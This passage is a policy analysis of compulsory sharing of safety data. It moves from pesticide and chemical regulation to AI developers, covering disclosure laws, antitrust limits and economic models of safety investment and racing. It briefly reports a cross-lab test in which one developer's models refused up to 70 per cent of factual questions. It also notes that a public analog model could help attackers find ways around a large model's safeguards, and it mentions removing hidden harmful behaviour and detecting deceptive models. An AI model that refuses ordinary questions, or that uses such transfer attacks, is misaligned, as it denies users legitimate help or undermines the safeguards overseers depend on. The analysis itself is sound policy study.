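Neither system has produced a complete record of who paid what, because most companies settle in private. An early FIFRA case shows how widely the possible sums can vary. In 1983, arbitrators decided what PPG Industries owed Stauffer Chemical for relying on its data. They put PPG's equal share of the data's cost at about $1.5 million, but estimated that entering the market early was worth about $14 million to PPG.

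FIFRA does not specify which of these figures arbitrators should use. A payment based on cost lets competitors enter cheaply but may leave the first company with little reward for going first. That reward is larger if the payment is based on value, but such a payment, which works much like the royalties on a compulsory patent licence, can take most of what a competitor would gain by entering. Companies that can't predict which approach arbitrators will take may struggle to decide whether to run the tests or wait. Arbitrators had issued only two decisions by early 1985, so companies had few precedents.

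REACH bases payments on cost, which leaves companies less to argue about, but they still disagree about what an old study would cost today, how much the lead registrant should charge for its administrative work, and whether a newcomer needs a particular study at all. The agency has ruled for owners in some disputes and for newcomers in others. The number of disputes is a poor guide to how fair the prices are, because a small firm may pay too much to avoid a delay, or stop selling the substance, instead of disputing the price.

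### Did firms run fewer tests?

REACH has almost certainly prevented some duplication. By 2018, the last deadline for existing substances, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations for about 21,500 substances, roughly four per substance. If every company had done all its own tests, laboratories might have repeated many studies several times.

Compulsory sharing may have avoided fewer than three-quarters of the tests, because companies might have shared some results voluntarily and those with small sales needed fewer tests. Registrants also avoided many animal tests by predicting a substance's hazards from data on similar substances, which they might have done under other rules.

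It is even harder to tell whether the duty to share led companies to run fewer new tests. Both laws require tests before a company can sell, so companies had to run many of them whatever they thought of the sharing rules. The rules also applied to the whole industry at once, so there is no similar group of exempt companies to compare. Comparing US pesticide research before and after 1978 would not isolate the effect of sharing, because the government was also asking for more safety data in those years. Patents on new ingredients also make the effect harder to measure, since they can keep competitors out for much of the period of exclusive use.

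In 1996, Congress made a change that might provide better evidence. It offered companies up to three extra years of exclusive use of their data if they registered a pesticide for minor uses, such as crops grown on small areas. Researchers could compare how the number of new tests changed for these crops and for major ones. A larger rise for minor crops would suggest that companies respond to the length of exclusive use, though other policies to help growers of those crops could also have caused it.

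Sharing rules may lower the quality of tests even if firms run just as many. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found that about three-quarters of the registrations it checked lacked important safety information. The agency chose many of them because it suspected gaps, so the proportion among all registrations was probably lower. Sharing may not have caused these gaps, since companies also save money on tests they don't share. But in a joint registration, one poor study can affect every company that relies on it, and the regulator loses the chance to compare independent results.

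Both laws also require companies to report new evidence of danger, including evidence from voluntary tests. A company that suspects an unlisted hazard is therefore in much the same position as the worried firm in the example above. Regulators can order further tests. In the US, the EPA can require everyone who sells an existing pesticide to provide new data, and a company that neither helps with the tests nor offers to share the cost can lose its right to sell the pesticide. But the agency needs a reason to request the data, and the company with the strongest grounds for suspecting a problem may be the least willing to look for it.

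## What must AI developers share today, and with whom?

AI developers must give governments and the public some safety information, but they have to share much less with competitors than pesticide makers do. As of late 2026, no AI safety law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to require a developer to give safety research or compute to a competitor. Rival laboratories voluntarily exchange some warnings and test results, but competition law may discourage them from exchanging more.

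### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A company that offers one of the most capable models in Europe must evaluate it for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office can also demand technical documents, including evaluation results, and access to the model itself.

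Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice. Under its safety chapter, they send the AI Office their plan for managing severe risks and a report on each new model. They must normally let independent evaluators test the model. They must also file a first report on an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public gets summaries at most, and companies can remove commercially sensitive details from them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

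One rule in the AI Act requires developers to explain a model's abilities and limits to businesses that build products on it, some of which compete with the developer's own. But the rule covers only what a business needs to know to use the model, not the research behind it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. Competitors may learn from it what kinds of accident to look for, though probably not how to prevent them.

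The table shows who receives what under the duties already in force. "Code" marks commitments that bind only companies that have signed the EU code.

| What developers share | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Public | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | EU (code) | No duty | California | No duty |
| Evaluation results | EU; California, in summary | EU (code) | California, in summary | No duty |
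| Incidents | EU; California | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Model access | EU, on request | EU (code) | No duty | No duty |
| Safety research | No general duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Compute | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |

Competitors can learn from a rival's published safety plan which dangers it tests for, but rarely enough to copy its methods.

SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but it doesn't require companies to contribute chips. Some developers buy computing time from a rival, as Anthropic does from Google, but those contracts are voluntary.

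New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's duties resemble California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois audits, required by SB 315, will check whether developers meet their obligations. In October 2026, California passed further laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

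Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The bill closest to a national standard is the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It originally would have stopped states from adding duties in these areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors released a revised outline in November that would preserve stronger state laws.

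Anthropic has also drafted a bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would have 72 hours to warn the department of certain imminent dangers. Like the state laws, the draft directs information to the government and the public rather than to rival developers.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to hire an independent auditor and to have an independent board committee oversee these measures.

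The auditor reports to the board committee. The Accord is voluntary and contains no promise to show the results to the public or to other companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies' results might be hard to compare even if both published them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This is the closest the Accord comes to sharing between rivals, but each company can decide how much to reveal at the meetings.

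The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they met government officials on 3 December and agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim for a first review by their board committees by the same date.

In June, the president ordered a separate, voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The government discussed the rules with developers at the White House in August but did not publish them, as the title of Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) indicates. Smaller laboratories therefore could not consult the rules to learn what the government expected.

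### What laboratories share by choice

Many developers published safety plans before any law required them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and notes that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary.

Developers exchange information privately mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up in 2023. In March 2025 its members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities of frontier models. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a trainee safety researcher, notes that the published description doesn't appear to cover solutions, such as methods for controlling a model that acts on its own. It is also unclear how binding the agreement is.

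A member gives up little by warning the others of a new kind of attack, since the attack threatens its own models too. It could lose more by describing the best defence if customers value that defence.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety evaluations on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help with simulated misuse.

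A developer's own tests may miss a weakness they weren't designed to find, so a rival's tests can be useful even when the rival shares none of its research. But this exercise covered only models already on the market, so the companies could not use the results to decide whether to release them, and neither had to show a competitor what it was working on.

The newest commitment is to give outside evaluators lasting access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026 as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, evaluators from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as employees to a company's systems, training and safety practices. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this step and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised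 to match it.

Embedded evaluators could see research that companies never publish. They would not normally pass it to a competitor, and companies would probably stop admitting them if they did. But an organisation that works inside several laboratories could still learn which kinds of test find the most problems, and use those tests in all of them.

### Do laboratories hold back safety research?

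*On closed-door AI safety research* argues that laboratories may keep important safety findings to themselves for commercial reasons. A laboratory that customers regard as the only safe one can win business, and one that has already solved a safety problem will comply more easily if the law becomes stricter. A laboratory might also hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because critics would ask why it wasn't using it, and it might avoid publishing a problem it can't solve.

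There is good evidence that some safety work stays unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was not published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on extreme risks was published. Both could be right, since French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech and self-harm.

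The evidence for a commercial motive is thinner:

- At Google DeepMind, the *Financial Times* reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. This applied to research in general, not only to safety.
- At OpenAI, the former employee Steven Adler said that he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to extreme risks. Gao said that he felt no such pressure, but added that he might not be typical.
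- At Anthropic, two researchers said that staff were largely free to publish. One recalled a policy of publishing safety research even at a commercial cost, though not everything came out.

These are recollections from a handful of people, several of them anonymous, and nobody has measured how much safety research each laboratory withholds or determined why. The essay suggests that harmless reasons probably explain most of the withholding. Writing a good paper takes time that a busy team may not have, and many small engineering improvements don't seem worth a paper. Publishing some findings could also do harm by helping attackers or making models more powerful.

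Evidence from the self-driving car industry makes the commercial motive more plausible. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work in it and found that companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But buyers of self-driving cars care a great deal about crashes, and AI developers have less to gain from secrecy if their customers pay little attention to safety.

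Unpublished research may also spread more widely than laboratories' publication policies suggest. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which would mostly benefit laboratories whose staff know one another. Those laboratories would therefore learn less from a disclosure law than outside researchers would.

The essay considers a legal duty to publish safety research but expresses doubt that it could be enforced. Regulators would have to decide which research counted as safety research, and some work serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback to make models behave as people intended, but it also made chatbots commercially successful.

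### How competition law gets in the way

Competing firms take a legal risk when they agree on how to run their businesses. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the firms intended. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

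Two laboratories that exchanged a method for detecting deceptive models would probably have a good defence against an antitrust claim. An agreement to pause development whenever a model proved dangerous would be much riskier, because cartels also restrict output. Felstead argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter companies from projects that a court would allow.

Companies have reason to worry about lawsuits. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that the heads of the other three companies publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it.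 Crowell & Moring warn that the regular meetings under the White House Accord could raise similar concerns.

The lawsuit is about the pace of development, though, not sharing safety research. Katz and Ordover warn that firms may use joint research to slow technological progress, but this concern applies more to a pause than to an exchange of test results.

Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

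- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law already protects joint research by making courts weigh its benefits and by limiting damages to the actual loss instead of three times as much. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow, temporary exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger.
- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about AI risks, as it did for information about cyber threats in 2015.
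- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Laboratories could ask the Department of Justice to review a particular project before they start it.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, and Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

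Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the largest companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with concerns, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

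Competition law probably explains only part of the secrecy. A laboratory that publishes a safety method on its own makes no agreement with anyone, so it has little to fear from the Sherman Act. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have left unreleased models out of their joint exercise for fear of regulators, but they also had commercial reasons to hide those models from each other.

A federal law requiring developers to hand over specified findings would avoid much of the legal problem, because they would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement. It would not remove the commercial reasons for secrecy, and it could affect how much a laboratory spends on safety research.

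### The proposal for small public models

The analog models that Upadhyay and colleagues propose would give competitors far more than any current law does. A developer would have to publish the analog's trained parameters under a licence that allows almost any use, describe the training data in general terms, and provide scripts or documents that let others reproduce the analog. The scheme would be voluntary for a year and then compulsory. Regulators could fine a company that didn't comply or suspend its future releases.

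Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the public analog, and the developer could apply them to the large model while keeping that model private.

Upadhyay and colleagues break down their estimated cost of $92,759 as follows:

| Step | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the analog | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Teaching it to imitate the large model | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
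| Hosting for three years | – | $1,813 |

They allow for doubling this to pay for staff, which would bring it to about 0.2 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model.

The estimate is probably much too low, because the analog must be trained on the same data as the large model. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so an analog with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the parameters would need about 0.5 to 5 per cent of the computing. If the large model cost $100 million to train, the analog would cost between $500,000 and $5 million. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this relationship, but reply that the analog can reuse the data preparation and software from the main training run. That would save labour but not chip-hours.

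Meta's published figures for its Llama 3.1 models also suggest that the estimate by Upadhyay and colleagues is too low. The version with 8 billion parameters, the size they use, took 1.46 million chip-hours to train, about 250 times as many as they allow. At the hourly price in their table, that would cost about $18 million. Training this version still took less than 5 per cent of the chip-hours that Meta needed for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which had 405 billion parameters. A large developer could afford such an analog, but it would cost far more than the proposal claims.

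The developer could lose more from what competitors might learn. Upadhyay and colleagues would let it withhold its most valuable methods and the details of its data. But documents good enough to reproduce the analog would probably reveal some of those methods, and leaving them out might make the analog less useful for research.

The analog might also take customers from the smaller, cheaper models that developers sell. Upadhyay and colleagues respond that Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from access to its models after it released Llama. This is weak evidence about companies like Anthropic or OpenAI, because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and chose for itself which models to release.

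Safety methods developed on an analog also may not work on the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment, led by one of them, in which researchers used a correction they had found in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to remove a hidden harmful behaviour from models with up to 3 billion. In another experiment, corrections carried over from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The larger models in these experiments were six to eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models.

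If safety methods carry over from the analog to the large model, attacks may too. Someone could use the analog to find ways around safeguards and then try them on the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues propose a security check before release and a delay of up to three months, but the large model could remain in use for much longer. Nobody can recall an analog once people have downloaded it.

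## When would compulsory sharing of AI safety research and evaluations leave investment intact?

AI developers who had to share their safety research would probably keep doing it if the findings mainly protected their own products, if accidents at other companies also cost them money, or if those companies shared the cost of the research. They would be more likely to stop if the main benefit of the research was making their products safer than their competitors' products. These predictions come from theoretical models that nobody has tested in the field.

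### Three developers and one finding

Suppose three developers sell similar AI models, and one of them could find a way to stop its model from helping hackers. The research would cost 10 and save that developer 6 in expected losses, such as compensation and lost customers after an accident. If the developer kept the finding private, it would also win business worth 5 from customers who wanted the safest product. Its total return would then be 11, so it would do the research.

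Now suppose the law makes the developer give the finding to both rivals. The developer no longer has the safest product, so it loses the 5. But it also benefits when its rivals become safer, because an accident at one AI company can frighten customers and bring stricter rules for all of them. Say this benefit is worth 1.5 per rival. The return is then 6 + 3 = 9, and the developer drops the research.

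All three companies are worse off as a result. The research would have cost 10, and the shared finding would have been worth 9 to each company, or 27 in total. If each rival paid the developer 1, the developer's return would be 11 again, and each rival would still be 8 better off than if nobody did the research.

The same reasoning works for any number of developers, *n*. A developer that must share does the research if

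*s* + (*n* − 1)(*h* + *p*) ≥ *c*.

Here *s* is how much the finding reduces the developer's own losses, *h* is what the developer gains when one rival becomes safer, *p* is what each rival pays the developer, and *c* is the cost of the research. Without the rule, the developer compares *c* with *s* + *a*, where *a* is the value of keeping the finding secret. The rule therefore lowers the return only if *a* exceeds (*n* − 1)(*h* + *p*).

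### Waiting for a rival to do it

A payment of 1 may not be enough if the rivals could do the same research. A developer that does the research ends up 1 better off. If it waits and a rival does the research, it pays 1 for the finding and ends up 8 better off, so all three might wait.

How much each rival must pay, *p*, depends on *q*, the chance that one of them will do the research if the developer doesn't. The developer gets 2*p* − 1 from doing the research and an average of *q*(9 − *p*) from waiting, so it does the research only if *p* is at least (1 + 9*q*)/(2 + *q*).

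| Chance that a rival does the research | Smallest payment needed from each rival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 12.5% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.20 |
| 100% | 3.33 |

When the developer is sure that a rival would do the work, it needs 3.33 from each of the other two, which splits the cost equally among the three. But waiting can be expensive because it leaves the developer's own product unprotected. If the delay cost the developer 2, payments of 2.67 would be enough even when it was sure that a rival would do the work.

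A regulator could stop developers from waiting for one another by choosing who does the research, much as EU chemical companies must pick one firm to run a missing animal test. Payments of 0.50 would then cover the cost. But a chemical regulator knows which tests it wants, while AI developers may be the only people who can tell which safety research is promising.

Payments also have to cover research that fails. If half of such projects succeed, each finding costs 20 on average, and each rival would have to pay 5.50 for the developer to break even. The rivals would still gain, since the finding is worth 9 to each of them.

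### What else would keep the research going

Payments matter less when the developer needs the finding for itself. If the finding saved the developer 10 in losses, the developer would do the research even if it had to share the results with rivals. Research on stopping a company's own AI agents from damaging its computers may be an example, because the company bears the damage even if no customer hears about it.

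How much rivals' accidents harm the developer can also determine whether it keeps investing. If each safer rival spared the developer 2 in harm instead of 1.5, it would break even without any payment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an AI disaster comparable to Three Mile Island would hurt the whole industry's reputation. A smaller accident might instead send a rival's customers to the developer, which would then lose by making its rivals safer and would need larger payments.

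Secrecy may be worth less than 5. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they may not pay more for a safer one. If secrecy were worth only 2, the return without a sharing rule would be 8 and the developer would not do the research. With the rule, the return would be 9, and payments of 0.50 from each rival would be enough to get the developer to do it. In that case, compulsory sharing makes the research more likely.

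Liability can raise what the developer saves. Suppose that the finding prevents 15 in expected harm from each company's product, but a company pays for only 6 of it. If courts made it pay for 10, the developer would do the research even after sharing. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, calculate how much a company should pay if it is to launch a new AI system at the right time. Their formula is

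*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*),

where *L* is the company's liability, *D* is the total harm and *C* is the benefit to customers for every 1 of profit. If customers gain half as much as the company does, *C* is 0.5 and the liability for a harm of 15 is 10. The company should pay for less than the full harm because it keeps less than the full benefit, and full liability would make it too cautious.

Choi and colleagues designed the formula for launch timing, so it may not lead to the right amount of research. It also assumes the company can pay, but Askell and colleagues note that a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost more than everything it owns.

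Companies may also care about more than profit. In the example, the developer is only 1 short of breaking even when it has to share, so it would still do the research if its managers or staff thought protecting the public from hackers was worth 1. Askell and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that companies care only about profit, but they don't find this plausible. They warn that treating companies this way can lead them to care only about profit.

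### A required minimum of effort

The law could also require each company to do a minimum amount of safety work, so that none could leave it all to the others. But a badly set minimum can make products less safe.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for customers such as hospitals. The developer first sets the model's level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share, but each further safety improvement costs more than the last.

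A simple example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the product earns 2 for each unit of safety and the companies split this equally, so each receives 1 per unit. A company that adds *x* units pays *x*². Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 units, because any further improvement would cost it more than the extra revenue it would receive. The product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

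The government now requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.8, which it already exceeds. With this requirement in place, the developer can do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.8. The developer then earns 0.80 at no cost, more than its profit before. The specialist makes only 0.16, and the product is less safe than it was without the law.

| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the finished product | Safety reached | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
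|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Requiring a minimum amount of safety work from both companies prevents the developer from doing none. If the minimums are somewhat higher than what the companies would have done by themselves, both can make more money. Each company keeps only half of what its own safety work earns, so it does too little without a legal guarantee that the other will do more.

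Laufer and colleagues show that a weak safety minimum that applies only to specialists can backfire whenever the developer would otherwise have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit. These conditions cover a wide range of cases. But in Tsoy's model of a similar supply chain, a minimum for either side never reduces the total amount of safety work. He attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

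The timing of negotiations probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, companies negotiate the price of access after the developer has done its safety work, so customers that face a strict minimum will pay more for a model that already comes close to meeting it. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree beforehand on how to split the revenue, and the developer gets no reward for reducing the specialist's work.

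Neither model includes a duty to share research with competitors, but the danger that Laufer and colleagues describe could also arise under such a duty. If only the largest of three developers had to do a minimum amount of research and then share it, the other two could stop doing their own. Setting a minimum for all three would prevent this. The minimum would have to specify something harder to fake than a budget, since companies can relabel other spending as safety research.

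### Who should receive the money

Tsoy's model also helps show where a payment or subsidy would have an effect. Companies that buy access to an AI model can add their own safety training, and they add less when the developer does more. Suppose a travel agency wants its chatbot to have 100 units of safety training. If the developer increases its share from 40 units to 70, the agency cuts its own from 60 to 30, and the chatbot is exactly as safe as before.

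Subsidizing the developer would therefore achieve little at this point, because the subsidy would mostly replace the agency's spending. Subsidizing the agency would make the chatbot safer, because the agency would aim for more than 100. Once the developer provides more than 100, the agency adds nothing, and only subsidizing the developer raises safety further.

The developer's safety training helps every company that uses its model, so the developer gains more from that training when it has many customers. Tsoy suggests that a government could tax the whole supply chain to subsidize the developer, an arrangement that resembles the payments between rivals in the three-developer example. He also finds that developers do more safety work when customers pay a flat subscription than when they pay by usage.

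### When less spending is safe and more research is not

Safety spending may fall under a sharing rule only because developers have stopped duplicating each other's work, so a fall doesn't mean that AI systems have become less safe. A government that judged the rule by developers' safety budgets could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical scenario in which researchers make a breakthrough in AI safety and share it with every company and government. Several years later, the AI systems in use are just as risky as before, even though nobody cut safety research or kept the results secret.

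Robert Trager and four colleagues built the model behind the app in 2022. Modeling Cooperation, which developed the app with Trager, explains the puzzle by risk compensation. Developers can make a system more capable by accepting more risk. When a breakthrough makes each level of performance safer, they can keep the same performance at lower risk or get more performance at the same risk. A developer that fears losing to a rival may choose more performance.

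For example, suppose that each unit of performance adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster. If developers choose a performance of 5, the risk is 10 per cent. A breakthrough that halves the risk per unit would lower this to 5 per cent if developers kept performance at 5, but the risk would return to 10 per cent if competition drove them to a performance of 10.

But developers can't raise performance forever. If raising it beyond 8 is too expensive, the risk after the breakthrough is 8 per cent. A second breakthrough that again halves the risk per unit lowers the risk to 4 per cent, because developers can't raise performance any further.

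Shared safety research therefore helps most when developers are reckless, because they are already pushing performance as far as they can. If developers in the example had been at 8 from the start, the first breakthrough would have cut the risk from 16 to 8 per cent. With more careful developers, only large improvements are certain to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough could also make higher performance affordable, which would remove some of the benefit even with reckless developers.

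Risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit of a safety measure, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. For AI, according to the web app, competition could cancel all of it. In the app's model, a safety breakthrough could make matters worse, but only under special assumptions, and the app describes this as very unlikely in practice. If the risk stayed the same, users would get a more capable system, while people who don't use it would bear the risk without that benefit.

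Making a dangerous technology safer may lead firms to advance it further or to stop sooner, depending on whether the danger ends when they stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) is a theoretical study of firms that keep advancing such a technology. In its main version, the danger ends when the firms stop, and a higher risk at every stage always makes them stop sooner, so safety research that reduced the risk at every stage would keep them going longer. If the technology stays dangerous after they stop, making it safer leads them to stop sooner, because firms that already face a severe danger have little left to lose by going on, and a safer technology gives them more to protect.

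If risk compensation is strong, a sharing rule would work better alongside a limit on the risk of the finished system. A developer that had to keep that risk below 5 per cent couldn't use all the gains from a safety breakthrough to improve performance. Regulators would then have to measure the risk, which is much harder than checking whether a company has shared its research.

### Learning from a rival's launch

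Developers can learn about safety from a competitor's product as well as from its research. Choi and colleagues study two companies that each decide whether to launch a new AI system now or wait. A launch shows everyone whether the system is safe. A company that waits can test its own system privately, but the test may miss a danger. Because the two companies use similar methods, a danger in one system suggests the other has it too. The company that launches first keeps more than half of the customers if its system is safe.

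Their formulas give the average profits below for two made-up cases. In each case, the two companies' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with equal probability. A safe system earns 100 in each of two periods. An unsafe one causes a loss when it is launched, and the companies then withdraw it. In the case with weak tests, the loss is 160, a test finds 70 per cent of dangers, and the first company keeps 60 per cent of the customers. In the case with perfect tests, the loss is 120 and the first company keeps 80 per cent of the customers.

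| What the companies do | Weak tests, small head start | Perfect tests, large head start |
|---|---|---|
| Both launch now | 10 each | 20 each |
| One launches and the other waits | 0 for the first, 20 for the other | 30 for the first, 10 for the other |
| Both wait and test | 4.6 each | 25 each |

With weak tests, each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Neither wants to run the experiment for the other's benefit, so both wait and earn a combined 9.2, although they would earn a combined 20 if one went first. With perfect tests and a large head start, each company does better by launching. They earn 20 each, but would have earned 25 each if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

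The model assumes that a company's test results stay private. Requiring companies to share them would help when tests are weak. If each company's test misses different dangers, the two tests together would find 91 per cent of dangers instead of 70 per cent. Each company would then earn 21.4 by waiting, more than it could get by launching early. If the tests were perfect, sharing would not stop the race, because a second test would add nothing.

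However, these figures leave out the cost of testing. Suppose each test costs 10. One shared test is worth 13 to each company, so either would be willing to run it. A second test would add 8.4 for each company, or 16.8 in total, but neither would pay 10 for it alone. Under a duty to share, they would run only one test, although two would be better for them together. If one company paid 1.6 towards the second test, the other could run it without a loss.

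Sharing findings may also make companies' systems more alike. Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so the companies expect to compete later and a head start becomes more valuable. Similar systems can also fail together, since a flaw in a shared safety method would affect every developer if they all adopted it.

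The model assumes that a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. That may be true of a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. But if an accident could be irreversible, society would gain much less from letting one company go first so that the others could learn.

### Does it help to know how close the race is?

Published evaluations may reveal how capable a developer's models are, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether that is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which developers can improve their performance by cutting safety. The developer with the highest performance always wins, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. They found that when the developers are bitter enough rivals, the risk of disaster rises as they learn more about each other's capabilities.

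*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a disaster in this model leaves every developer with nothing. Suppose winning is worth 1 and a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5. Cutting safety by 10 percentage points raises performance by 0.1.

If the leader is 0.4 ahead in capability, it can be 80 per cent safe. The laggard would have to cut its safety below 40 per cent to overtake, and it doesn't try because winning with a 40 per cent chance of a payoff of 1 is no better than losing with an 80 per cent chance of 0.5. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead, it can be only 20 per cent safe, by the same reasoning. Developers that discover they are nearly level therefore take very large risks.

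Emery-Xu, Park and Trager think this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Luck and unexpected discoveries also affect who wins. Suppose two developers are level, and either could accept a 5 per cent risk of disaster to get slightly ahead. If the lead guaranteed victory, taking the risk would raise a developer's average payoff from 0.75 to 0.95. If the lead raised the chance of winning only from 50 to 52 per cent, the payoff would fall to about 0.73, and the developer would not take the risk.

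*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022) models a race between AI developers in which secrecy is more dangerous than openness unless small leads nearly always decide the winner. But if luck matters most, developers take no risks at all, whatever they know. A preliminary draft of the paper explains that developers who know they are far apart have little reason to cut corners, while those who don't know where they stand may do so just in case.

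Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a case in which the losing developer's system can cause a disaster. Weaker developers then take more care, because their safety matters even if they lose. But every developer also relies more on the others' care, and this free riding has the larger effect, so overall risk rises. They suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leading developer as one remedy.

Their evidence from real companies is limited. They observed that leading AI laboratories published their capability results and still invested in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. But the laboratories might have invested in safety for other reasons, and they have since become more secretive. The authors warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

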